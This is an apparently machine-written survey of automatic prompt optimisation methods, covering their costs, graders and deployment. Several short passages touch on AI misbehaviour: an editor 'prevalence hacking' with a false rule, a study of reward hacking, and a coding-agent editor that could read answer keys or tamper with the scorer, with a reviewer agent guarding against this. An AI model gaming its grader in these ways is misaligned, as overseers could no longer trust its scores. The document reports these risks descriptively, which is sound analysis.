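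Despite the tie, GEPA led by 6 points on HotpotQA and by nearly 5 on LiveBench-Math, while sampling led on HoVer, PUPA and IFBench. Chen suggests that sampling does well where the task depends on following precise instructions, and that reading the runner's failures may help more where the runner has to reason or search in several steps. A larger budget did not fully remove GEPA's advantage on HotpotQA. At 6,120 rollouts, sampling reached 63.7 with GPT-4.1 Mini, close to GEPA's 65.0, but with Qwen3 8B the gap grew from 2 points to 3.

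The tie is imprecise. The scores come from single runs, and on 300 test questions the difference between scores of 65 and 59 has a standard error of about 4 points, assuming the two tests are independent. Much of even the HotpotQA lead could therefore be due to chance.

The budgets were also unequal. On HoVer, Chen first gave sampling 620 rollouts and got 45.7, which was below GEPA's score. Chen then raised the budget to 7,068 rollouts and reported the new score of 54.7, while GEPA got no second attempt. With the original HoVer score, sampling would average 59.6, about 1.5 points behind GEPA, on fewer than 700 rollouts per task. That would still be a good result for so few rollouts. Only the part of a gain that exceeds what sampling would have achieved should be credited to reflection.

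### What the editor gets from feedback

Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, examined how much feedback contributes when the editor does receive it. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet in every role and ran searches on expert-level science questions, arithmetic with invented operators, and logic puzzles about who is lying. They tried each configuration with and without a validation step, and ran thirty searches for each configuration without validation.

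Melcer and colleagues replaced the correct answers in the training data with false ones and found no significant drop in test accuracy on any of the three tasks. If a critique worked like a gradient, the false answers should have pushed the prompt in the wrong direction. Leaving the answers out lowered accuracy on the liar puzzles but not on the other two tasks. The separate critique that gives the method its name also made little difference. The editor usually did about as well when it read the errors and wrote the new prompt in a single step, although the longer chain of critiques did better on the liar puzzles when the loop did no validation.

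Their explanation is that the editor mostly adds general advice, for example about the answer format, reasoning step by step, or keeping the answer short enough to finish. Such advice helps even if the labels on particular examples are wrong. This would also explain why accuracy on the training examples was about the same after ten passes through the data as after one.

A result from *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* fits this explanation. In one search that used 445 grader calls, GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, from 85.2% to 90.8%. Among other things, the new prompt specified the answer key's format, such as exact values instead of decimals, so some answers that had nearly matched the key now matched it. A person's attempt to improve the prompt raised the score by 2 points, which was not statistically significant.

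However, the gains also depend on what the editor is given. When Melcer and colleagues asked it to reword the prompt without showing it any examples, accuracy did not improve. Asking it to improve the prompt, also without examples, helped on the science questions and the arithmetic. Showing it the runner's answers worked better than either request on the arithmetic and the liar puzzles.

One of the best prompts for the liar puzzles raised test accuracy with a false rule. The right answer is occasionally "unknown", but the runner gave that answer far too often. On a puzzle where one person's honesty was impossible to determine, a critic model's feedback wrongly stated that all three people had definite answers. The editor then wrote a rule that these puzzles always have definite answers, which helped because definite answers are much more common. Melcer and colleagues call this prevalence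 hacking. When the feedback came straight from the answer key, the editor typically wrote more accurate advice, such as trying several approaches before concluding "unknown", but the runner often gave up early anyway and accuracy was lower.

Trying more candidates also helped in at least one setting, the liar puzzles, where picking the best of five new prompts at each step beat accepting every edit untested. Testing only one new prompt at each step, and rejecting it if it was worse, gave no significant benefit. The improvement therefore seems to have come from more chances at a good prompt, which Chen's sampling method also provides. Melcer and colleagues caution that they could have missed smaller effects. Thirty searches would usually be enough to detect a large difference, but most of the configurations with validation had only five.

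### Revising a single prompt

In *Naive Prompt Optimization*, Chang and Chen (2026) kept a single prompt rather than a pool and had a teacher model revise it repeatedly after reading the runner's results, including its failures. This matched or beat GEPA with fewer rollouts, and its advantage grew as the teacher got stronger. A strong editor may work out in one revision what a weaker one would find only by trying many branches.

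Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues (2026), in *Simplicity is Enough*, got similar results with ReAPO, in which the editor is an agent with tools for running the system, looking through the results and changing the prompts. The editor chooses which failures to inspect and when to return to an earlier version. It examines up to fifteen of the worst answers, and the loop returns the prompt with the best score on the training set. With GPT-4.1 Mini as both editor and runner, ReAPO had the highest average on four of the six tasks that Agrawal and colleagues used. It needed two to seven times fewer rollouts than its competitors.

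Dumitrescu and colleagues also tested GEPA's published prompts five times each. On AIME-2025, GEPA's average with GPT-4.1 Mini was no higher than ReAPO's 50.7, although Agrawal and colleagues had reported 59.3. Chen's rerun of GEPA scored 48.0, and the seed prompt scored 40.0 there instead of 49.3. Whatever the cause, two tests of the same model on the same thirty problems can differ by nine points, so a lead of that size on this exam is weak evidence that one method is better.

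Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, compared three searches of increasing sophistication: a random search that uses the runner's errors, a genetic algorithm, and a team of agents that can run code to diagnose problems. None was best on all three benchmarks. Agrawal and colleagues' experiment with parent selection is still the clearest evidence that a better search rule can improve results, but it compares ways of managing a pool of prompts, so it doesn't show that a good editor does better with a pool than with a single prompt.

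### The case for a stronger editor

The editor in the ticket example had to identify what two failures had in common to write the payment rule, and a model that sorts those tickets wrongly may not be able to do that. A stronger editor may also be able to add information about the task that the runner lacks. The extra cost of using one is modest because the editor makes few calls compared with the runner.

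Weak editors sometimes fail. Zhang, Yuan and Avestimehr (2024), in *Revisiting OPRO*, tried OPRO with Mistral 7B and models from the LLaMA 2 family and found it of limited use. They recommended plain instructions that state the goal and the method. In *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, GPT-4o-mini revised its own instructions for six tasks. The revised prompts averaged between 74.0% and 74.3%, no better than the original prompts' 74.5%. Using the same worked examples for every question raised the average to as much as 77.8%, and using a search to pick the five most similar examples for each question raised it to 78.3%.

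But Qwen3 8B is also a small model, and it raised its own average score by roughly ten points in both Agrawal and colleagues' experiments and Chen's. Perhaps small models have become good enough at writing instructions since 2024, or the tasks explain the difference. GPT-4o-mini's six tasks were mostly short questions with a fixed set of possible answers. A good instruction helps less there than in a system that must search Wikipedia several times.

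Agrawal and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 Mini the prompts that Qwen3 8B had written for itself, unchanged. These prompts raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for the prompts it had written for itself. On HoVer, Qwen's prompts scored higher, 54.7 to 51.7. The weaker editor therefore produced about three quarters of the average gain, even though its prompts had been developed on a different model.

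A strong editor's knowledge may matter more on public benchmarks than on a company's own work. Dumitrescu and colleagues tested ReAPO with GPT-5 as editor and without its tools for inspecting the runner's behaviour. ReAPO stayed competitive on the public benchmarks but fell well behind on specialised business workflows. They suspect that GPT-5 had seen a lot of material like the public benchmarks in training and could write useful advice without studying the failures. It was very unlikely to know how one company handles its insurance claims. Published gains from a frontier editor may therefore overstate what it would achieve on a private task, especially if it sees few examples.

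A stronger editor can also fail. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), GPT-5 Mini edited prompts for Qwen3 8B in a GEPA search with a budget of about 8,000 grader calls. The aim was for Qwen3 8B to endorse a user's actions in the same cases as a human adviser had. No edit improved on the original prompt, so the search returned it unchanged. A single instruction may be a poor way to convey hundreds of separate human judgements.

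### Strong editors and weak runners

The editor's prompt is sometimes too complex for the runner. In *Rethinking Prompt Optimizers*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue that large models tend to write wordy prompts full of instructions, which may lead a small runner to miss the main point or reason at such length that it goes wrong. They give examples of small models answering a question incorrectly after GPT-4 had rewritten it. They trained their own 7-billion-parameter editor, MePO, on prompts that a small model had written to be clear, precise and brief.

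Their benchmark results are better evidence for MePO than for the claim of harm. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues compared MePO with BPO and FIPO, two other small editors whose training data came from prompts written by large models. With LLaMA 3 8B as runner, average accuracy on five benchmarks was 48.8% for the original questions, 53.0% with BPO, 53.2% with FIPO and 57.1% with MePO. BPO and FIPO also improved average accuracy for the other three runners.

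Another reason not to apply this finding directly to GEPA is that GEPA tests each new prompt on the runner, while MePO rewrites each question as it arrives without checking whether the new wording suits the runner. GEPA can therefore reject a long prompt that lowers the score, but it can choose a shorter one only if the editor writes one.

Prompt length is a practical concern for the smallest models. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents that run on small models, limits prompts to 512 tokens for models under one billion parameters, 1,024 for those under three billion and 2,048 for those under seven billion. These limits are design choices, but a GEPA prompt can easily exceed them. In Chen's experiments, GEPA's prompt for AIME-2025 had 1,330 tokens, while the prompt from sampling had 227 and scored the same. On PUPA, GEPA's prompts had 1,180 tokens and scored lower than those from sampling,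 which had 270. Chen attributes the lower score to special cases that the editor had drawn from individual failures and that did not apply to the test examples.

Worked examples may suit a small runner better than a longer set of rules. In *Influence of Prompt Engineering on Small Language Models for Guarded Query Routing* (2026), small models had to send each question to the right department or reject it if it fell outside the system's scope. Worked examples gave the best score for four of the seven runners, and GEPA for none. Mistral 7B scored 90.9 with examples and 82.9 with GEPA. However, the examples made the prompt longer and the router slower.

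Ruangtanusak, Taveekitworachai and Pipatanakul (2025), in *Talk Less, Call Right*, worked on a competition in which GPT-4o-mini played characters in a game. The characters had to stay in role and also call functions, for example to look up an item's price. The team tried two kinds of automatic optimisation. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 was asked to improve the prompt without seeing examples of what had gone wrong. The other was ProTeGi, with GPT-4o-mini grading the answers. The team reported a single score for automatic optimisation, 0.538, without saying which method produced it. The baseline scored 0.519, and rules the team wrote by hand scored 0.571.

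Ruangtanusak and colleagues wrote those rules after reading failed conversations. In 6 of 13 turns they examined, the character missed a function call, and in 5 it spoke when it should have called the function first. They added a rule that it must act before speaking. Claude Sonnet 4 couldn't have known about these failures from the prompt alone, however capable it was. The team also added software that rejected malformed calls, so the wording of the rules can't account for all of the improvement.

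It isn't clear whether stronger runners gain more or less than weaker ones. In Agrawal and colleagues' experiments, GEPA added 12.2 points to GPT-4.1 Mini's average and 9.6 to Qwen3 8B's. In Chen's, Qwen3 8B gained more, with 11.4 points to GPT-4.1 Mini's 10.9.

### Changing only the editor

An experiment to measure the effect of a stronger editor would change only the editor and keep the runner, search method, meta-prompt, data, grader and number of rollouts the same. Each search would need several repetitions, because two runs with identical settings can end with different prompts. The final scores would come from a holdout set. Repeating the experiment with plain sampling and with GEPA would show whether a strong editor makes an elaborate search less useful, as Chang and Chen's result suggests.

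Dumitrescu and colleagues come closest to separating the editor's effect from the search's. They used ReAPO to write prompts for GPT-4.1 Mini, first with GPT-4.1 Mini as editor and then with GPT-5. On AIME-2025, the stronger editor raised the average score from 50.7 (95% confidence interval 48.7 to 52.7) to 54.0 (51.3 to 56.7). The gain is small, and the intervals overlap.

They also compared two searches, both with GPT-5 as editor. On AIME-2025, GEPA scored 44.7 and ReAPO, the simpler search, scored 54.0, so the choice of search mattered more here than the choice of editor. However, the two methods give the editor different information about the task, and scores on this exam have varied a lot between tests.

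Chen ran a more controlled comparison with StablePrompt, an optimiser that trains its editor by reinforcement learning on the scores its prompts earn. Chen switched this training off and left the rest of the method unchanged, with Gemma 1.1 7B as both editor and runner. On classification tasks, the trained and untrained editors scored within half a point of each other. The trained editor led by 1.8 points on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, and by 2.3 on tasks with open-ended answers.

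On a third group of tasks, in which the editor has to infer an instruction from examples, the trained editor led by 4.4 points after 30 passes through the data. The untrained editor closed that gap after 100 passes. Extra passes could therefore make up for a weaker editor on those tasks, although Chen did not test the trained editor at 100 passes.

Biddulph and Carroll also varied the editor, but they compared three frontier models and were studying reward hacking, so their experiments provide little evidence about how strong editors compare with weak ones.

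A team can run a small version of the full experiment on its own task. It could start with the runner as its own editor and plain sampling as the search, which Chen recommends as a standard baseline. It could then switch to a stronger editor while keeping plain sampling, and finally return to the original editor and replace plain sampling with GEPA. Most of the money goes on rollouts, because each comparison needs several searches to distinguish a difference of two or three points from noise.

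## Running the loop for a deployed model

The company that sorts support tickets must first choose a runner it can afford to use on every ticket. It then has to collect examples, write a metric, pick an editor, set a budget, run the search and install the winning prompt. Azarkhalili's *Prompt Optimization for Language Models with DSPy GEPA* goes through the same steps for solving mathematics problems, in a notebook for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools.

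### The runner

The first choice is the runner, because it will handle every request while the product is live. Azarkhalili chose GPT-4.1 nano, which costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens, about 90% less than the full GPT-4.1. DSPy's *Reflective Prompt Evolution with GEPA* lists tutorials that tune similarly small runners, including one in which GPT-4.1 nano looks for backdoors in code written by a larger model.

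GEPA's documentation cites an estimate by the data company Databricks that serving accounts for over 95% of AI spending at 100,000 requests. It also says that Databricks cut costs ninetyfold by using GEPA on company agents, and that open models with GEPA-tuned prompts beat Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5. The prompts improved performance by 3 to 7%. A prompt doesn't change a model's price per token, so most of a ninetyfold saving must come from using a cheaper model, which the prompt makes good enough to use.

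A cheap runner still has to be able to do the task, and the seed prompt's score gives an early indication of whether it can. But a bad setting can also cause a low score. *FAPO* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 Mini and the newer GPT-5.4 Mini with the same limit of 16,000 tokens per answer. The newer model's hidden reasoning also counted towards the limit, and its final answers were often very short or malformed. With the original prompt, it scored 31.8 on LiveBench-Math, compared with 50.3 for the older model. It became competitive only with a limit of at least 24,000 tokens and more reasoning effort. It's worth ruling out such causes before paying for an editor to reword the prompt.

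### The examples

The ticket company already has examples because its staff have sorted tickets for years, but other teams have to pay for labels. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) reports that three operations analysts at the bank Nubank labelled each customer conversation, and the majority label was used. The analysts also wrote an explanation of each decision, which was later given to the editor. The bank masked customers' identities and financial details, which matters when the failures will be sent to another company's model.

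Gupta and colleagues put 40% of their examples into training, 30% into validation and 30% into the holdout set. Azarkhalili used 112 problems for training, 22 for validation and 90 for the holdout set. Testing each candidate takes less computation with a small validation set, but with 22 problems a single answer moves the score by 4.5 points. Dumitrescu and colleagues argue that a team with few labelled examples may do better without a validation set, because the editor can then read every example.

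### The metric

In these tools, the grader is a function called the metric. Azarkhalili's metric returns a score of 1 or 0, and its written feedback for the editor contains the correct answer and a full worked solution.

The scoring part of that metric has two bugs. It ignores everything after the decimal point, so it marks 14.9 as correct when the key has 14.4. It also turns any answer without digits into 0, so if the key has option C and the runner picks option A, both become 0 and the runner gets the point. The data probably included such questions, because the finished prompt has a rule about option letters. Testing the metric on a dozen deliberately wrong answers would have exposed both bugs in a few minutes.

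Dumitrescu and colleagues tested ReAPO with GPT-5 as editor and GPT-4.1 Mini as runner, and found that detailed feedback mattered most on unfamiliar tasks. On a calendar-scheduling task, the original prompt scored 51.4%. An editor that could inspect individual results raised the score to 71.1%, while an editor that saw only the overall score lowered it to 36.1%. On the more familiar task of writing database queries, hiding the individual results lowered the score by less than a point.

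### The editor and the budget

Optimisation tools have separate settings for the runner and the editor. The table compares GEPA, the version of GEPA inside DSPy, and *promptolution* (Zehle, Heiß and colleagues, 2025), an open-source library built around OPRO and several evolutionary methods.

| | GEPA | DSPy | promptolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runner | `task_lm` | The program's own model, set with `dspy.configure` | The model given to the predictor |
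| Editor | `reflection_lm` | `reflection_lm` | `meta_llm` |
| Budget | `max_metric_calls` | `max_metric_calls`, or a preset such as `auto="light"` | Number of steps, or a cap on tokens |

GEPA's documentation pairs GPT-4.1 Mini as runner with GPT-5 as editor. Azarkhalili chose an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model as editor. The runner and editor can also be the same model, as in Zehle and colleagues' example.

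GEPA's budget setting counts how often the metric runs, so it doesn't directly limit spending on the editor. The editor makes few of the calls, but its share of the bill is larger than its share of the calls. Azarkhalili's notebook gives the runner's share of calls as 90 to 95% in one passage and 99% in another. The higher figure fits the notebook's counts of about 16 editor calls and more than 2,000 runner calls.

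Suppose the ticket company runs twenty rounds. In each one, the editor writes one prompt and the runner tries it on 50 validation tickets, which makes 1,000 runner calls and 20 editor calls. Let a runner call cost one unit. An editor call costs more per token and is also longer, because the editor reads several failures and writes a whole prompt, so let it cost 30 units. The total is then

$$20 \times 50 \times 1 + 20 \times 30 = 1{,}600 \text{ units}.$$

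The editor makes 2% of the calls but accounts for 600 units, or 37.5% of the cost. Its share is higher if the search drops weak edits early, as GEPA does. Suppose the runner first tries the old and new prompts on three training tickets each, and only half the edits go on to validation. The runner then makes 620 calls, and the editor's 600 units are nearly half the total cost. In that case, halving the editor's price would save more than halving the validation set would.

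The company pays for the search once, but it pays for the runner on every ticket. If the search costs $C$ and the tuned runner replaces a larger model, the search pays for itself after

$$N = \frac{C}{c_{\text{large}} - c_{\text{small}}}$$

requests, where $c_{\text{large}}$ and $c_{\text{small}}$ are the two models' costs per request. If the larger model costs 10 units per ticket and the tuned runner costs 1, then $N$ is 1,600 / 9, or about 178 tickets. A company with thousands of tickets a week could repeat the search many times and still come out ahead.

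If the company was already using the small runner, however, a better prompt saves nothing per ticket and may add to the cost, because the runner has to read it every time. At GPT-4.1 nano's price, another 1,000 tokens of instructions would cost $10 over 100,000 tickets. Azarkhalili's whole experiment, including the tests before and after, cost less than $0.50, so a team that looks only at the cost of the search will miss the larger expense. The longer prompt is still worth its cost if it prevents even a few dozen misrouted tickets.

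The search itself costs little. Dumitrescu and colleagues calculated that running it on six public benchmarks cost a total of $17.40 for ReAPO and $64.50 for GEPA, with GPT-4.1 Mini in both roles. With GPT-5 as editor, ReAPO took 5.3 hours in total and GEPA took 20.5. Zehle and colleagues capped each search at a million tokens, which cost less than $0.15 with Gemma 3 27B. These figures exclude the time people spend labelling examples and writing the metric, which will often cost more than the model calls.

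### Installing the prompt

After the search, the team compares the new prompt with the old one on the holdout set. In Azarkhalili's run, the runner solved 47 of the 90 held-out problems before the search and 52 after. Some searches end with a worse prompt, in which case the team should keep the original. When Dumitrescu and colleagues used ReAPO to tune an agent that routes customer enquiries, with GPT-4.1 Mini as runner, the test score fell from 79.8% to 76.3%. In a separate test on product questions, with GPT-5 as both editor and runner, GEPA lowered the score from 83.7% to 73.3%, while ReAPO raised it to 92.6%.

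Installing an optimised prompt can be as simple as replacing one string with another. The promptolution library returns plain text that fits into any application. DSPy returns a program, so it suits software already written in DSPy. A developer can still print the finished instruction and copy it elsewhere.

The team should also check that the new prompt works with the rest of its software. On an insurance task, one of ReAPO's early edits told the agent to give its answer as plain text instead of through the submission tool. The affected conversations ended without an answer that the grader could score. ReAPO revises a single prompt, so every later version contained the mistake. The final prompt still scored 80.2%, up from 57.3% for the original, but GEPA reached 90.3%.

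A holdout score measures performance only on past examples, so Nubank released each new version of its card-delivery agent to 1% of traffic first and increased the share later.

### Results from companies

Nubank has more than 100 million users, and its agents handle questions about card deliveries, debts and credit limits. Gupta and colleagues used GEPA to tune the prompts of the LLM judges that check the agents' conversations. The runner, GPT-4.1 Mini, acted as the judge, and GPT-5.1 was the editor. People revised the agents' own prompts, guided by the judges' assessments.

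The tuned judges agreed with the analysts more often. Accuracy rose from 58.1% with a short handwritten prompt to 73.0% on whether an agent had checked the card-delivery data properly, and from 68.9% to 88.9% on whether an agent had verified the customer's input. But always giving the more common answer to the second question would have scored 77.8%. The test set had only about 27 conversations, so the tuned judge got roughly three more right than that rule would have.

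The card-delivery agent's customer satisfaction score, based on whether people would recommend the service, was 37 points higher than the previous system's. The share of customers who solved their problem without a human rose by 29 points. These gains reflect the whole development process. The old system could only search a knowledge base and transfer the customer to a person, while the new one can look up a delivery and reissue a card. Tuning the judges probably helped the team choose well among versions, because versions with fewer failures according to the judges also tended to have more satisfied customers.

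*Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost* (Nambiar, 2026), which O'Reilly published in December, describes a situation closer to the ticket company's. Nambiar adapted the instructions to each model on a banking benchmark and measured success on held-out tasks at three budgets. In one configuration, a larger model took over in difficult situations, so better instructions can't explain all of that configuration's performance. The costs exclude developer time, and the method depends on being able to tell successful runs from failed ones.

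### Coding agents as editors

A coding agent is a language model that can read and edit files and run commands, so it can carry out the whole loop by itself. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, comes with instructions for building applications on Anthropic's models, documented in Anthropic's *Claude API skill*. The copy of those instructions on agentskill.sh's *claude-api* page refers to a guide for hill-climbing, which means repeatedly making changes and keeping those that raise the score.

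Lance Martin of Anthropic explained the procedure in a talk in New York in October 2026, which Huxiu, a Chinese news site, reported in *Anthropic 工程师：别再用老办法写提示词了，它正在拖累你的Claude* (2026). Claude Code splits the examples into a training set and a test set, reads only the training failures, and scores both sets after every change. If the training score climbs while the test score stays flat, the changes are probably too specific to the training examples. Martin's example was an optimiser that added a text-recognition tool because one benchmark question needed it, although real users never would. Because Claude Code uses the test set in every round, a team still needs separate holdout examples.

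Martin also used the procedure to cut costs on a synthetic benchmark of about 50 support tickets. The original setup used Claude Opus 4.8 with high reasoning effort. Claude Code first tried Opus 5 with low effort, which scored much better for slightly less money. It then tried the smaller Sonnet 5, which was far cheaper but lost some accuracy, and recovered the loss by editing the prompt. The final setup cost 90% less than the original and scored higher. As in the Databricks example, most of the saving came from changing the model. Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* reports a smaller result from tuning this kind of text, in which the company's tool made Claude invoke the right instructions more reliably for five of six public skills.

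In each round of Cisco's FAPO, Claude Code runs the current system on the training examples, works out which step caused the failures and proposes one change. A second agent reviews the proposal for leaked examples and tampering with the scorer. The loop keeps the change if the validation score improves, and stops after 50 versions or ten rounds. Claude Code tries prompt edits first. If those stop helping, it may change settings or add steps to the system.

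FAPO beat GEPA in 15 of 18 comparisons, by 14.1 points on average across all 18, even though GEPA had Claude Opus 4.6 as its editor. The largest gains came from changes to the system itself, which GEPA wasn't allowed to make. On IFBench, for example, Claude Code added ordinary code that forces answers to meet the constraints. FAPO led by an average of 33.8 points in the six comparisons where Claude Code altered the system, and by about 4.3 points in the twelve where only the prompt changed.

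The access that makes these changes possible also creates a risk. GEPA's editor receives and returns text, whereas FAPO's works in a folder that also contains the examples and the scoring code. Under FAPO's rules, the editor can see individual training examples but only total scores for validation and test. Kassianik and colleagues acknowledge that the separation between tasks is "a workspace boundary rather than an operating-system sandbox". It relies on folder layout, conventions and the reviewing agent, so an editor that broke the rules might read an answer key or change the scorer. ReAPO's editor has less access because it can't execute code.

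### When the runner changes

The company will eventually replace its runner. The editor wrote its rules in response to one model's mistakes, and the next model will make different ones. Some of the old rules will then be unnecessary, and no rules will address the new model's weaknesses. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this problem "model drifting" in *PromptBridge*, a paper on transferring prompts between models.

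Prompts that work well on one model have long been known to work poorly on another. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Lu and colleagues in which one ordering of worked examples gave 88.7% accuracy with one size of GPT-2 and 51.6% with another. The problem is milder in newer models. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tuned prompts for eleven models on a test of whether one statement follows from another, then swapped the prompts between models. On average, a prompt tuned for a different model lowered accuracy by 1.4% compared with the model's original prompt. Transfer in one direction was also a poor predictor of transfer in the other.

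Kassianik and colleagues found that the best prompt can differ greatly from one runner to the next. The task was to classify software vulnerabilities by their underlying weakness, and all three runners started from the same four-line prompt. GPT-5 did best with 23 lines of rules about easily confused categories, which raised its accuracy from 72.1% to 76.1%. For a specialised 8-billion-parameter model, extra rules disrupted the answer format. Its best prompt had two lines and raised accuracy from 63.9% to 71.0%.

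In other experiments, much of the gain carried over. Agrawal and colleagues saw this when they moved prompts from Qwen3 8B to GPT-4.1 Mini. Dumitrescu and colleagues later moved prompts the other way, from GPT-4.1 Mini to the newer Qwen3.5-9B, and also ran ReAPO afresh on the Qwen model. The table shows the Qwen model's scores with each prompt.

| Task | Original prompt | Tuned on GPT-4.1 Mini | Tuned on Qwen3.5-9B |
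|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 60.2 | 68.9 | 67.1 |
| HoVer | 36.9 | 53.5 | 57.1 |
| AIME-2025 | 63.0 | 65.0 | 72.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | 63.2 | 71.4 | 71.6 |

The transferred prompts delivered about 80% of the average gain from tuning afresh. Tuning again helped on HoVer and probably on AIME-2025, but helped little or not at all on the other two benchmarks. Each model edited its own prompts, so the editor changed along with the runner and the comparison isn't a pure test of transfer.

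Changing the runner can also reverse which of two prompts is better. On the privacy task PUPA, GEPA's prompt beat ReAPO's with GPT-4.1 Mini, 93.0 to 91.4. With Qwen3.5-9B, ReAPO's prompt won, 95.9 to 90.5, because Qwen followed that prompt's strict privacy rules more closely.

Prompts may transfer more easily within a model family. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) trained a model to write instructions for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the same instructions helped two related models on a bracket-matching task. The smaller Flash-lite rose from 42.5% to 47.5% and the larger Pro from 72.5% to 80%, though Pro still scored below Flash, which reached 91%. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), worked examples cut to a minimum for one model usually still worked on five others, but the prompt shortened for one Qwen model failed on all five.

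Whether a rule transfers to a new model seems to depend on what the rule is about. *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models*, an Amazon paper that used 128,000 labelled examples, found that instructions about meaning transferred reliably, while rules for output structure and provider-specific formatting needed adapting. The ticket company's payment rule should therefore transfer to a new runner, because it describes how the company works. A rule that stops the old model from adding a comment after the queue name may be useless to the new one.

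The new model may also need instructions that the old one didn't. When Nubank moved an agent from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the agent stopped looking up customer data before replying. GPT-4.1 had inferred that it should do this, but GPT-5 needed an explicit instruction, and adding one fixed the problem. In most other respects, the GPT-5 version had fewer failures, although its replies were longer. Martin also advises removing outdated instructions. Requests to think step by step or double-check everything can make recent Claude models use more tokens without doing better, and contradictory rules that an older model would have ignored can confuse a newer one.

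The company should therefore test both the seed prompt and the tuned prompt on the new runner's validation tickets, and start the next search from whichever does better. It can reuse the labelled tickets and the metric, so the second search costs little more than the model calls.

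## Who grades the edits, and whether models favour their own work

The ticket company can grade every edit against its staff's past decisions. Suppose it now wants the runner to write replies to customers as well. The company can't grade these replies against an answer key, so it needs another grader. The model that writes the edits is the obvious candidate because it is already part of the process and is probably the strongest model in it.

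### Four ways to grade an edit

Grading takes the least compute when the editor reads the old and new prompts and decides which is better, because this needs only one call and no rollouts. None of the optimisers described so far relies on this comparison alone. *Modular Prompt Optimization* comes close, because it adds its critic's suggestions to the prompt without a step that could reject them.

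The model that edits the prompts can instead judge the runner's outputs. *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) uses GPT-4o as the runner and GPT-5 as both editor and judge. The loop draws two prompts from a pool, and the runner produces outputs with each. GPT-5 compares the two sets of outputs against a plain-language description of the task, picks the better set and explains what was wrong with the other. In a separate call, GPT-5 uses that explanation to rewrite the losing prompt, and the new version joins the pool. The judge never sees the prompts, so it can't give credit for claims in a prompt about the quality of its results.

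The judge can also come from the same model family as the editor. In *Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini as both runner and judge, and either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o, which is from the judge's family, as editor. In each round, the editor reads the best prompt so far with its answers and writes a new prompt. The runner answers three questions with the new prompt, and the judge compares the new answers with the old ones four times, in randomised order. A round therefore takes eight model calls, and ten rounds cost about $0.15.

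The last option is a grader that doesn't depend on the editor's model, which can be an answer key, a program or a person. APE and OPRO use answer keys, and Nubank used its analysts' labels. These graders don't inherit the editor's biases, but they can still be faulty. Wahi's acceptance gate, for example, let through a placeholder in place of a rubric.

Using a model as the judge can work well. Xiang and colleagues searched for prompts without using known answers, then tested the final prompts on five benchmarks that had them. The prompts averaged 66.9, compared with 66.6 for OPRO, which did use the answers, and 61.6 for the bare questions. In a further test on spatial directions, GPT-4o-mini scored 97.8 when it filled all three roles and 97.2 when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the editor.

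PrefPO can run with or without an answer key. With one, GPT-5 sees the correct answer beside each output. Singhal and colleagues tried both versions on nine reasoning tasks, ten times each, and on six tasks the two versions scored within 1.5 points of each other. On the other three, withholding the answers from the judge cost a good deal:

| Task | GPT-5 answering by itself | PrefPO with answers | PrefPO without answers |
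|---|---|---|---|
| Movie recommendations | 82.4 | 85.9 | 77.4 |
| Geometric shapes | 82.0 | 91.5 | 80.7 |
| Pronoun puzzles | 72.0 | 81.8 | 67.7 |

On the pronoun puzzles, more training examples helped the version given the answers but not the version without them. Singhal and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 could not reliably tell which outputs were better. That is plausible, since GPT-5 itself gets more than a quarter of these puzzles wrong. But it did no better on a task about judging causes, where it scored 70.6 and withholding the answers made no difference. Optimisation added only about four points on that task in either version, so there was less improvement for poor grading to reduce.

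The editor seems to matter more than the judge. Singhal and colleagues started with GPT-4o in both roles. Switching only the editor to GPT-5 raised performance on an instruction-following test by 11.5%, while switching only the judge raised it by 6.1%. A team can therefore get much of the benefit of a strong editor while using a different model as the judge.

Open-ended tasks such as writing and role-play are harder to assess. For these, Xiang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini choose the prompts and GPT-4o judge whether the final outputs had improved. The optimised prompts won more often, but the final grader was a larger model from the same family as the one that had selected them, so its preference is weak evidence that people would agree. Xiang and colleagues accept that shuffling the order can't remove every bias from the judge, but argue that the overall trend is safe because a verdict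 only guides the next round. In their algorithm, though, the verdict also determines which prompt is kept, so a bias that always points the same way could steer the whole search.

When the same model edits a prompt and grades the edit, its verdict can be wrong for three reasons. It may favour text it wrote, it may hold the same mistaken belief that led to the edit, or it may be grading in the conversation that produced the edit, with the arguments for the change still in its context. These problems need different remedies. Starting a new conversation removes the arguments but not the mistaken belief, and hiding who wrote the text may reduce favouritism but doesn't make the judge better informed.

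### Reading an edit predicts its effect

Even an unbiased editor that approves its edit by reading it is predicting how the runner will behave under the new instructions, and measuring that behaviour requires running them.

*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared an editor's predictions with the results of its edits. The paper's loop improves a coding agent by changing its prompt, tools, memory and surrounding code. GPT-5.4 is both the agent's fixed underlying model and the editor. With each edit, it must list which of 89 command-line tasks the edit should fix and which it might break, and the next round tests those predictions.

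| | Predictions that came true | By chance | Actual changes it had predicted | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks fixed | 33.7% | 6.5% | 51.4% | 10.6% |
| Tasks broken | 11.8% | 5.6% | 11.1% | 5.4% |

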